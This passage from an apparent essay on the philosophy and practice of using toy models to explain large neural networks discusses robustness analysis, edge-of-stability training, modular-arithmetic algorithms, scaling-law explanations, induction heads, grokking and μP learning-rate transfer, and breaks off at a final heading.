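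He also gave an example of misleading agreement. Two models imply that species with a high rate of increase, r, have smaller average populations. One is the logistic equation

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population and K is the size its environment can sustain. The other is a system of many predators and prey. But in these models a high r also makes a population crash faster when it is too large, which was never part of the intended meaning of r. The result can even be reversed by subtracting px from the right-hand side of the logistic equation, to represent outside predators. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which increases with r.

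### Whether agreement is evidence

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) objected that agreement among false models is not evidence. If biologists knew that at least one model in the family was true, anything implied by all of them would have to be true. But they usually know that every model is false, so it is unclear why a shared implication should be true of nature.

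Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, replied by breaking the method into four steps:

1. Find a result that the models share.
2. Find the core structure that produces it in each of them.
3. Interpret that structure empirically, as a claim about causes in the world.
4. Test how far the models can change before the result disappears.

This check yields a conditional claim that if the core the models share is present and nothing interferes, the result will follow. In Volterra's fish model, for example, the core is the way predators and prey affect each other's growth, and the result is the effect of fishing on their numbers. Weisberg's conditional can be true even if every model in the family is false in other ways. In the argument from toy to target, it supports the step from a feature F to a result R, but not the claim that the target has F.

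McLoone, Orzack and Sober renewed the objection in 2025. If a result follows logically from a model's assumptions, it follows whatever nature is like, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from the derivation. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, answers that real modellers are not perfect reasoners and often don't know which assumptions a result needs. When they rederived Volterra's result without assuming that prey have nowhere to hide, they learned that this assumption was unnecessary, which made it more likely that the core was responsible for the result.

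Lehtinen concedes that this alone is not empirical evidence, and adds that modellers gain almost nothing by varying only assumptions they already thought irrelevant. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* similarly distinguishes a small gain in confidence from high confidence, which would require showing that the result does not depend on any false assumption.

This exchange concerns models that scientists solve on paper. Training a toy network is an experiment on a real network, and Lehtinen accepts that agreement among experiments can be empirical evidence. Results from a family of trained toy networks are therefore direct evidence about networks of that kind, though extending them to a much larger network still requires an argument.

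### Counting independent models

An invented calculation shows how much depends on independence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a large network shows R. A toy model would show R with probability 0.9 if the large network does, and with probability 0.4 if it doesn't. When one toy shows R, the researcher's probability rises to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.49

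If three toys show R and their errors are independent, it rises to

(0.3 × 0.9³) / (0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.4³) = 0.83

But suppose all three toy models share the faulty assumption and so always produce the same result. The second and third then add no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.49.

Partial dependence is nearly as bad as full dependence. Suppose that when the large network lacks R, a shared assumption makes all three toys wrong together 30 percent of the time, and otherwise each is wrong independently with probability 1/7. Each toy is still wrong 40 percent of the time, as before, but three agreeing toys now raise the probability that the large network has R only to 0.51.

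Philosophers of climate science have a similar worry. Dethier describes a consensus that agreement among climate models adds little support to claims about the future, because the models are not independent enough. Nobody has good estimates for figures such as 0.9 and 0.4 in deep learning either, so the calculation is mainly useful as a warning against judging a result by how many models agree on it.

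### The edge of stability

The sharpness of a loss is its curvature in the most steeply curved direction, or formally, the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. On a quadratic loss with sharpness 2/η, each update of plain gradient descent with learning rate η reverses the previous one. Above that threshold, the updates overshoot by more each time. With a learning rate of 0.01, for example, the threshold is 200, and at a sharpness of 210 each overshoot is 1.1 times as large as the last.

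In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that training usually enters this region without breaking down. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each update from all the training data. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. The loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling in the long run.

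The family of networks was unusually varied:

| Setting | Networks |
|---|---|
| 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 | Eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with up to five activation functions, each trained with two different losses |
| All of CIFAR-10 | A ResNet and two versions of VGG |
| WikiText-2, a collection of text | A transformer |
| Artificial regression in one dimension | tanh networks with one hidden layer |
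| Random Gaussian data | Deep linear networks |

Cohen and colleagues also changed the threshold. When they lowered the learning rate η from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, changes the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness levelled off there. These tests are better evidence than a test on another architecture would have been, because theory had already predicted the new thresholds.

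Training without reaching the edge would be very slow. With extremely small steps, the sharpness of one VGG network rose from about 6 to 2,228. Staying below the threshold throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 updates, compared with 329 updates at a learning rate of 0.16.

### A network with four weights

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, reproduced part of this behaviour with four layers of one neuron each and the loss

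L = ½(1 − xyzw)²

The weights start in equal pairs, x = z and y = w, and stay equal during training. For positive weights, every perfect solution then has xy = 1 and a sharpness of 2(x² + y²). Solutions therefore exist at every sharpness from 4 upward, and the loss itself does not favour those near the threshold of 2/η. Yet with a learning rate of 0.2, where the threshold is 10, training from a wide range of starting weights ended with a sharpness between 9.9 and 10.

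To explain this, Zhu and colleagues followed two quantities. The error is b = xy − 1. The other, a, measures how far the weights lie on the sharp side of the threshold. Over two updates, approximately,

a → a − 4η^(3/2) b²

b → b + 8√η ab − 16b³

While a is positive, the middle term in the second line makes the error grow, and the cubic term stops the growth when b² is near √η a/2. Meanwhile, the error steadily reduces a. The error shrinks along with a, and both updates stop with the sharpness just below 2/η. Zhu and colleagues proved this for very small learning rates and a limited region of starting weights. Outside that region, training can be chaotic.

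A more general argument suggests what this toy has in common with larger networks. Suppose the weights oscillate by an amount u across a valley in the loss, and the valley's curvature S varies along its length. The oscillation adds ½Su² to the loss. Gradient descent reduces this term by moving along the valley towards smaller S, with a push proportional to u². Once S falls below 2/η, the oscillation dies down and the push ends. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) developed this account in *Self-Stabilization*, and theorists are still working on a general treatment, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

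The mechanism these models share may be that oscillation grows when the sharpness is above the threshold, and reduces the sharpness as it grows. This mechanism alone doesn't determine where training ends. Zhu and colleagues show that simple two-layer models, such as matrix factorization, also lose sharpness when they oscillate, but their sharpness usually ends well below 2/η because they lack the cubic term. They link this difference to depth. However, Cohen and colleagues saw the sharpness hover at 2/η in tanh networks with only one hidden layer, so depth cannot be the whole explanation. A nonlinear activation function may supply the missing term.

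The four-weight toy also explains only part of what happens in larger networks. In the region covered by the proof, sharpness starts above the threshold and falls to it during training, whereas in ordinary networks it first rises to the threshold. Cohen and colleagues did not know why it rises, but they found that it rises less in shallow or very wide networks and on easy tasks.

All the networks in their main experiments were trained on full batches, but language models in practice are not. With SGD, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, although larger learning rates still lead to lower sharpness. Testing a twelfth architecture could not have revealed this if it was also trained on full batches.

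### One algorithm or several

Networks that learn modular arithmetic also form a family, and researchers have analyzed many of them. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied uses the "clock" algorithm, which places each number on a circle and adds the angles using products of sines and cosines. If all networks that solve the task used this algorithm, that would be good evidence that training leads different networks to the same mechanism.

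Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a second algorithm, which they describe in *The Clock and the Pizza*. It also places numbers on a circle, but it starts by averaging the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. With ω for the frequency, as before, the identity

cos(ωa) + cos(ωb) = 2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) cos(ω(a + b)/2)

and its counterpart for the sine show that the midpoint lies on the line at angle ω(a + b)/2. The network can recover the sum from that line. But the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, so the score for a candidate answer c is roughly

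|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| cos(ω(a + b − c))

Researchers can tell the clock from the pizza because only the pizza's score has a factor that depends on a − b. For 0 + 56 modulo 113, the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle at the lowest frequency, and the pizza's signal has only 1.4 percent of its full strength. At twice that frequency they almost coincide, and the signal is above 99.9 percent. A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that some give a strong signal where others are weak.

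Transformers with learned attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those with fixed uniform attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Small changes in the settings could switch a network from one to the other, and some networks ran both at once. Test accuracy couldn't have shown which algorithm a network used, because both solve the task.

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set whose elements combine according to certain rules. Another is the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for every finite group. It assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), and scores a candidate answer c by

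trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the matrices are rotations or reflections, the trace is largest when their product is the identity matrix, which it is for the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle, and the score becomes 2cos(ω(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

They called their evidence for universality mixed. The networks they examined drew on the same family of solutions, but which matrices a given network used, and the order in which it learned them, seemed arbitrary. Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects, and described a different algorithm based on subgroups, which are smaller groups contained in the full one. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, tried to reconcile the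 two accounts. They turned their explanation into a proof of each network's accuracy, which is a demanding test because a vague explanation would guarantee nothing. For rearrangements of five objects, the proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for somewhat under half of the networks.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues (2025) look for a common description of the clock and pizza algorithms. They compare the networks' computation to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, under that theorem, a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 together determine its remainder after division by 15. In their account, the neurons for one frequency narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and several frequencies together leave only one.

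A sufficiently abstract description will fit almost any network that gets the right answers, so agreement at that level could be weak evidence. But the description McCracken and colleagues give does make a prediction that could have failed. For networks with more than one hidden layer or with learned embeddings, the number of frequencies needed should grow only as the logarithm of the modulus n. As a rough example, if each frequency leaves a third of the remaining candidates, five are enough for n = 113 and nine are enough for n = 12,769. They report that their experiments confirmed the logarithmic growth.

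Whether the networks learn one algorithm therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. The shared description may be enough to predict how many frequencies a new network will use, but the difference between clock and pizza matters for predicting which pairs of numbers will be difficult for it.

### Choosing a family that could fail

A useful family varies the assumptions that a critic would blame for the result. Levins did this when he added genetics to his third model. For a trained network, the obvious candidates are the optimizer, the batch size, the data and the architecture. If a critic attributes the result to the data, thirty fully connected networks that differ only in their random seeds are little better evidence than one.

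The family should also include models that lack the suspected core, where the result ought to disappear, as in the design of a single toy task. For example, climate scientists run their models without the rise in carbon dioxide, and Lehtinen notes that these runs typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1°C. The two-layer models provided a similar check for the edge of stability by showing that oscillation that lowers the sharpness is not enough to make it settle near 2/η.

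Researchers should decide in advance what will count as the same result. "Settles near the threshold" needs a stated margin, and "learns the same algorithm" needs a stated level of description. Without these, almost any two networks could be said to agree. Researchers should also publish the models in which the result fails, because leaving them out can make the result look more robust than it is.

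Having separate research teams build the models also helps, since the teams are less likely to make the same unexamined choices. The same is true of language models that different teams have independently trained to show a particular fault. But teams that start from the same pretrained network, or copy one another's training data, may still share a wrong assumption.

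## Testing whether the same phenomenon has the same cause in large networks

Several toy models can agree on a result, and a large network can show it too, yet the causes may still differ. Besides matching their curves, researchers can compare a toy with a large network in four more informative ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. The same dependence on the dials. Settings that strengthen, weaken or delay the phenomenon in the toy do the same in the large network.
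2. The same internal signature. The pattern of weights or activations behind the phenomenon in the toy also appears in the large network.
3. The same response to intervention. Removing or adding the mechanism changes the phenomenon in both.
4. The same quantitative law. A formula derived from the toy gives the right number for the large network.

Changing a setting may affect the toy model and the large network in the same way by coincidence, since some changes, such as adding data, help almost any kind of learning. An internal pattern found in both may be a by-product of the phenomenon rather than its cause. A successful intervention on the mechanism in the large network shows that the mechanism matters, though others may matter too. A correct numerical prediction is good evidence if the researcher calculated the number beforehand, because a wrong mechanism will seldom give the right number.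 An exponent fitted to the same curve it is supposed to explain is weaker evidence than a successful intervention. All four comparisons need only selected measurements of the large network, so researchers can avoid the extrapolator's circle of having to understand that network before they can justify using the toy model to explain it.

### Three explanations of one power law

As networks grow, their loss L falls roughly as N^(−α), where N is the number of weights. At least three unrelated toy models reproduce this power law.

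Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assume that the data lie on a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the input has numbers. Call its dimension d. If N weights let the network divide the surface into about N patches, each patch has a width of about N^(−1/d). A straight-line approximation within a patch is off by an amount proportional to the width squared, and the squared error squares that again:

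L ∝ (N^(−1/d))⁴ = N^(−4/d)

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that the exponent of the power law relating a network's loss to its size depends on d, the dimension of the manifold on which the data lie. They tested this by training networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks, which let them vary d and measure it and the exponent independently. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) also traces the exponents, for dataset size as well as network size, to the dimension of the manifold.

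*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) uses linear regression on random features of artificial data. The data come from many hidden variables whose variances follow a power law, which makes the loss follow a power law too. The right behaviour disappears if the data lack the power law or if the regression uses the data directly instead of random features.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), a network learns discrete skills, or quanta, starting with the most useful. Suppose skill k is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), and each skill takes up a fixed number of weights. A network that has learned n skills still fails on the rest, whose combined frequency is proportional to n^(−α). Since n is proportional to the number of weights N, the loss falls as N^(−α). If the network must also see a skill a minimum number of times to learn it, then it learns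 about D^(1/(1+α)) skills from D training examples, and the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

A manifold with eight dimensions and a set of skills with α = 0.5 give the same curve of loss against network size, in which each doubling of the number of weights reduces the loss by 29 percent. Researchers therefore have to use other predictions to tell the two accounts apart.

| Account | Source of the power law | Distinctive prediction |
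|---|---|---|
| Data manifold | The dimension d of the data | Changing d changes the exponent to about 4/d |
| Random features | Power-law variances in the data | The law breaks down once the network or the dataset outgrows the number of hidden variables |
| Discrete skills | Power-law frequencies of skills | Individual skills appear one at a time, and the exponent for data is α/(1+α), or 0.33 when α = 0.5 |

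Another problem with the random-feature account is that real networks learn their features. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* reports that trained features scale noticeably better than random ones, so a calculation with fixed features would probably get the exponent wrong.

The accounts may be compatible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses percolation, a model from physics in which neighbouring points are linked with some probability p. Below a critical value of p, the points form many separate clusters, and in one limit the model appears to reduce to discrete skills. Above it, the points form a connected manifold with a definite dimension. A dataset as mixed as web text could contain both kinds of structure. Superposition can also produce a power law.

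### In-context learning as gradient descent

A language model can often do a new task after reading a few worked examples in its prompt, even though its weights do not change. Researchers call this in-context learning. One proposed explanation is that the network carries out gradient descent internally, using the examples as training data.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) supports this with weights constructed by hand. The simplest case takes a few lines. Given N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a linear model that starts at w = 0, one update on half the mean squared error gives

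w = (η/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢ

so the prediction for a new input x is

w·x = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

An attention layer weights each earlier position by how well it matches the current one. If the match is xᵢ·x and the position contributes yᵢ, a layer without softmax computes the sum Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), up to the constant η/N. For the two examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with η = 0.4, the weight w = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ becomes 2, so the layer correctly answers 6 when x = 3.

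This is only an existence proof. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that a transformer that can implement an algorithm need not learn it in training. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* therefore also reports training attention-only transformers on simple regression problems. The trained transformers either behaved much like models fitted by gradient descent or ended up with the constructed weights. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes similar results by Akyürek and colleagues, whose transformers closely matched gradient descent and ridge regression, a classical statistical method. So in the toy setting, both the internals and the outputs of the trained transformers agree with the theory.

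Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that we can learn little about real language models from these results. Researchers trained the toy transformers only on regression problems and tested them on more of the same kind. Language models, by contrast, learn from ordinary text and develop in-context learning without anyone training them for it.

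Shen and colleagues looked for the signature in LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. At LLaMA's size, the construction requires tables of weights in which more than 99.99 percent of the entries are zero, and LLaMA's tables are much denser. The test is weak because rotating the coordinates in which the network stores its activations would make many of the zeros nonzero without changing what the network computes.

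Shen and colleagues ran a better test by varying the order of the examples, which does not affect the result of full-batch gradient descent. They gave LLaMA eight examples of a news-classification task in ten different orders. Its in-context predictions varied much more than its predictions after fine-tuning on the same examples, even with SGD or Adam, where order can matter. This is strong evidence that in-context learning is not exactly equivalent to the usual forms of gradient descent. It does not rule out an approximate version in which attention gives some positions more weight than others.

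They also compared the ten most probable next tokens after in-context learning with those after fine-tuning on the same examples. The two lists had less in common than the lists from two in-context runs with the examples in different orders. But most pairs of fine-tuned models, trained at different learning rates or for different lengths of time, also had little in common with each other, so a small overlap doesn't count specifically against gradient descent. The difference in accuracy is more informative. Fine-tuning gave 42 percent accuracy on the news task with eight examples and 69 percent with 512, while in-context learning achieved comparable results with far fewer.

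The constructed toy, however, runs gradient descent on a small model inside the network, not on all the network's weights. Shen and colleagues could test only two guesses about where such a model might be in LLaMA, because searching every subset of its weights was infeasible. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis and concede that a claim about all models and all tasks may be too strong. Their experiments do not rule out a narrower claim, for example one about prompts that contain numerical regression problems.

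### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-studied candidate for a mechanism shared by toy and large transformers. After the sequence A B C A B, an induction head makes C more likely. This normally takes two attention heads in different layers, and an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot do it. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each position. The later head attends to a position whose previous token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position.

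*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposes that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. The paper measures in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and over the same period this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

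The evidence for a causal link was much stronger in small models:

| Models | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Small, attention layers only | Removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning |
| Small, with fully connected layers as well | Removing induction heads greatly reduced it, but interactions between layers make their share uncertain |
| Full-scale, up to 13 billion weights | Induction heads and in-context learning appeared together, and some of the heads also matched translated words or abstract categories |

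Olsson and colleagues had no ablations (experiments that remove a component) for the full-scale models, and only about 15 snapshots of each large training run. They also offered a rival explanation, that a network may gain a general ability to combine its layers at that point in training, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time.

They tested the timing with a small change to the architecture. An attention head compares the current position with a "key" vector k at each earlier position j, and the modified network mixes each key with the one before it:

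k(j) → s k(j) + (1 − s) k(j−1)

The value of s, a number between 0 and 1, is learned in training. The change lets a single layer match on the preceding token. With it, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this adds to the evidence from ablations, because removing a head from a trained model shows that the model needs the head at that point, not that the head's formation gave rise to the ability. But the change made less difference in large models, and Olsson and colleagues rate it as weak evidence there.

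### Later ablations in larger models

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports ablations on two larger models, including Llama-3-8B. One task was to tell repeating letter sequences such as X H X H from random ones after ten examples. The intact model was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

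| Change to Llama-3-8B | 1% of heads | 3% of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the strongest induction heads | 59.7% | 51.5% |
| Block only their induction attention pattern | 65.3% | 58.7% |
| Disable random heads in the same layers | 85.9% | 79.7% |

Blocking the pattern did nearly as much damage as disabling the whole head, so it is unlikely that the heads mattered for some unrelated reason. Recall of lists also depends on induction heads. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), disabling 50 of them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced the probability of recalling the next item from 0.98 to 0.28, while disabling random heads reduced it only to 0.90. Other mechanisms may contribute as models grow. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance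 on artificial sequences, but one with 3 billion stayed above chance.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested whether larger models use the two-step mechanism by removing heads that attend to the previous token. In three models, this reduced accuracy on an induction task to between 0 and 0.3 percent, but the intact models had scored only 1 to 4.8 percent. In one of them, removing random heads also reduced accuracy from 4.8 to 1.3 percent, only slightly less than removing the previous-token heads did.

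The most serious challenge to the original claim is *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), which compares induction heads with function-vector heads. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over prompts for one task, inserted the average into a prompt with shuffled answers, and measured how much it raised the probability of the correct answer.

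Many heads score fairly high on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt disabled each type while sparing the strongest heads of the other. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In models with more than one billion weights, disabling function-vector heads substantially reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples, while disabling induction heads reduced it about as little as disabling random heads. In the smallest model, disabling the two types had similar effects, so ablations at that size did not reveal the difference seen in larger models.

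Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from how in-context learning is measured. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million weights, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The toy model's explanation therefore carried over better for this definition of in-context learning than for the other.

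Because the experiment spared heads that score high on both measures, it shows only that large models can do without pure induction heads on these tasks. The mixed heads might still rely on induction. Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment suggests that some do, at least for letter patterns. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000.

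Function vectors fit a suggestion by Shen and colleagues that a language model may recognize a task from the examples and then draw on what it already knows. In most models, inserting the vector restored most of the accuracy lost when the answers in a prompt were shuffled. But some process still has to compute the vector from correctly labelled examples, and that process could be gradient descent.

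The balance also depends on the architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split between the two measures in ordinary models, models that gain layers during training, and models that apply the same layers repeatedly. The last two kinds relied more on induction heads than ordinary models did.

Researchers have to intervene during training to find out whether large models need to form induction heads. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes such an experiment on models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion weights, which uses a masked loss to suppress copying throughout training. If a model trained this way still learns abstract tasks from examples, it did not need literal copying to develop that ability.

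### Grokking during pretraining

Grokking, or delayed generalization, is hard to define for a language model, which usually trains on each text about once and does not train directly on the benchmark questions.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report grokking in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion weights. It sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Li and colleagues took ten checkpoints from its public training run and counted a training text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They then lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

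Li and colleagues reported "local grokking", in which the loss on a group of training texts settles and accuracy on similar benchmark questions jumps some time later. They did not find grokking across the whole dataset. The jump follows largely from how they grouped the questions, which was by when the model's answers became consistently correct. If a group contains the questions that reached this point at the seventh checkpoint, the model got all of them wrong at the sixth and right from the seventh onwards. Accuracy in the group therefore jumps from 0 to 100 percent even if accuracy over all questions rises smoothly. The grouping does not build in the delay to the same extent, but they concentrated on texts memorized early, which leaves more time for a delay to appear.

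"Memorized" also means something different here, because with little repetition in the data, the loss on a text can settle before the model has trained on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not overfitting, and that earlier work might have called it generalization. It is therefore doubtful that OLMoE shows the same phenomenon as the toy models, but the four tests still help identify what evidence is missing.

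*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) shows in a solvable toy model that initialization, signal strength, regularization and the ratio of examples to dimensions jointly determine whether grokking occurs and when. OLMoE's checkpoints come from one training run, so they cannot be used to determine what changing these settings would do. Li and colleagues do find longer delays before generalization for texts memorized later, which they take to be harder.

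The internal changes seen in small networks that grok and in OLMoE have little in common. Networks that grok arithmetic develop circuits built from sines and cosines. In OLMoE, Li and colleagues found that similar texts came to follow more similar routes through the experts after memorization. The average difference between routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98. But with at most ten checkpoints, almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will be highly correlated. In the chemistry tests, even the training loss had a rank correlation of 0.95 with accuracy, which would implausibly suggest that the model answers questions better when it predicts text worse. Li and colleagues' theoretical argument also assumes the NTK regime, in which features stay almost fixed, so it doesn't easily explain a network that reorganizes itself.

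An intervention would be more informative than further correlations. Researchers could resume training from a checkpoint where the loss on a group of texts has settled, while holding the routing fixed. If accuracy on the matching questions still rose, the change in routing would be a by-product.

Researchers have also proposed quantitative laws for toy models, as in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay in passes through the data, from 99 percent training accuracy to 98 percent validation accuracy, and requires it to be positive for all ten random seeds. Neither the measure nor the requirement makes sense for a single training run that goes through its data about once.

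*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) stays closer to the original definition. It follows models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on five grammatical phenomena, and divides the test items into stand-ins for training and validation examples based on the models' exposure to the pretraining text. Accuracy became high on the training stand-ins first. A simpler explanation than grokking is that the models learned familiar constructions before unfamiliar ones, as almost any learner would. Varying the weight decay while keeping the text and its order the same would help separate the two explanations, because the models' exposure to each construction would not change.

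## Moving step by step from the toy to the realistic setting

The small networks that grok arithmetic differ from OLMoE in size, architecture, data and number of passes through the data. When the two behave differently, nobody can tell which difference is responsible. Bridging experiments address this by adding realistic features to the toy model one at a time, until it matches the realistic model or the result disappears.

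Liu argues that if researchers fully understand a toy model and the real model behaves differently, the behaviour must change somewhere on the path between them, abruptly or gradually. Researchers look for where it changes because they can then learn which feature the toy was missing. They usually move along the path by varying width, depth, data, optimizer or training length.

The order of the changes can affect which one a researcher blames for a failure. Suppose a result holds for a simple network on simple data and survives either a more complex network or more complex data alone, but fails with both. A researcher who makes one change at a time will blame whichever came second. Testing both orders takes only one more setting and shows that the combination is responsible. Five axes give 32 combinations, which is usually too many to train. Changing each axis alone in the toy and undoing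 each alone in the target takes fewer settings, ten besides the toy and the target themselves.

Liu gives the example of a diffusion model (a network that generates images by learning to remove noise) that behaved oddly on CIFAR-10. A student reproduced the behaviour with a simple network on two-dimensional data, but it was unclear whether the mechanism was the same, and the toy's measurement did not carry over to the real model. Liu advised starting from the realistic end instead, by keeping the large network and cutting the data to ten images, one prototype per class.

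Liu does not report what came of this, but the design also lets the researcher compare the large network's output with an exact ideal. If x is one of ten equally common images xᵢ plus random noise of standard deviation σ, the best guess at the original is a weighted average of the ten, with weights proportional to exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/2σ²). The researcher can measure how far the network departs from this ideal, then add images and see what changes.

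### Why the best learning rate depends on width

Developers would like to tune a small network and reuse its settings in a large one, but with the usual initialization and learning rates this often fails. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, explain why with a linear network that has one hidden layer of n neurons:

f(x) = (v·u) x

The input weights u start with a standard deviation of 1 and the output weights v with 1/√n. One update with learning rate η adds ηθu to v and ηθv to u, where θ depends on the example and the loss. The output becomes

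f(x) = (v·u + ηθ u·u + ηθ v·v + η²θ² u·v) x

The term u·u is a sum of n squares that average one, so it is about n, and the output changes by about ηθn. One update therefore moves the output 32 times as far at width 8,192 as at width 256. For a network with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between these widths.

Dividing every learning rate by n stops the output from blowing up, but then the input weights hardly contribute. The corrected scaling is the Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP, which came out of the work on infinitely wide networks. Here it starts v with a standard deviation of 1/n, divides the learning rate for v by n and multiplies the one for u by n. The table gives the size of each contribution to the change in output, in units of ηθ:

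| Source of the change | Usual scaling | Usual scaling, all rates divided by n | Corrected scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update to the output weights | n | 1 | 1 |
| Update to the input weights | 1 | 1/n | 1 |

The rules for Adam are different, and its learning rate for the weight matrices between hidden layers has to be inversely proportional to the width.

### From 40 million weights to 6.7 billion

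Yang, Hu and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. They shrank the width to 256, which left about 40 million weights, searched for good settings at that size and copied them to the large model. The search used 7 percent as much compute as the large training run. The resulting model did better than the published one of the same size on most of the reported tests, and about as well as the published model with 13 billion weights.

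The researchers disclose two flaws in the comparison. They retrained the original model as a baseline but mistakenly gave it a different type of attention. They also had to train their own model with 32-bit numbers, because it kept diverging, while the baseline used 16-bit numbers. A smaller experiment on machine translation is cleaner. For the same compute, they could try 64 settings on a network with 4 million weights or five on the target with 40 million. Over 25 repetitions of the search, settings found on the small network gave a median translation score of 35.33, compared with 35.00 for settings found on the target. Copying the small network's settings to the target without the corrected scaling made training diverge.

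For the method to be useful, the best learning rate has to settle at a smaller width than the loss does. If the loss settled equally early, there would be no reason to train the large model. Yang, Hu and colleagues could not explain why the learning rate settles first. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) also notes that convergence of the best setting as networks grow is not enough for effective transfer.

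Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, points out that the GPT-3 experiment never checked whether the copied settings were the best ones for the large model. He trained transformers of four sizes with the corrected scaling and three base learning rates, and got these losses:

| Weights | Rate 1/256 | Rate 1/64 | Rate 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 3.791 | 3.766 | 3.814 |
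| 40 million | 3.016 | 2.983 | 3.004 |
| 600 million | 2.513 | 2.459 | 2.466 |
| 10 billion | 2.238 | 2.167 | 2.169 |

A learning rate of 1/64 was best at every size. But its advantage in loss over 1/16 shrank from 0.048 to 0.002 as the networks grew, so 1/16 might be best at the next size up. A finer search did find that the best rate drifted slightly. This drift is small compared with the drift under the usual scaling, where the best of the rates Lingle tried fell by a factor of four each time the width quadrupled. Under the usual scaling, training a network of width 2,048 at the best rate for width 128 gave a loss of 7.2 instead of 2.7. The corrected scaling also failed in some common setups, such as when the normalization layers had trainable scale factors.

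### The right prediction for a different reason

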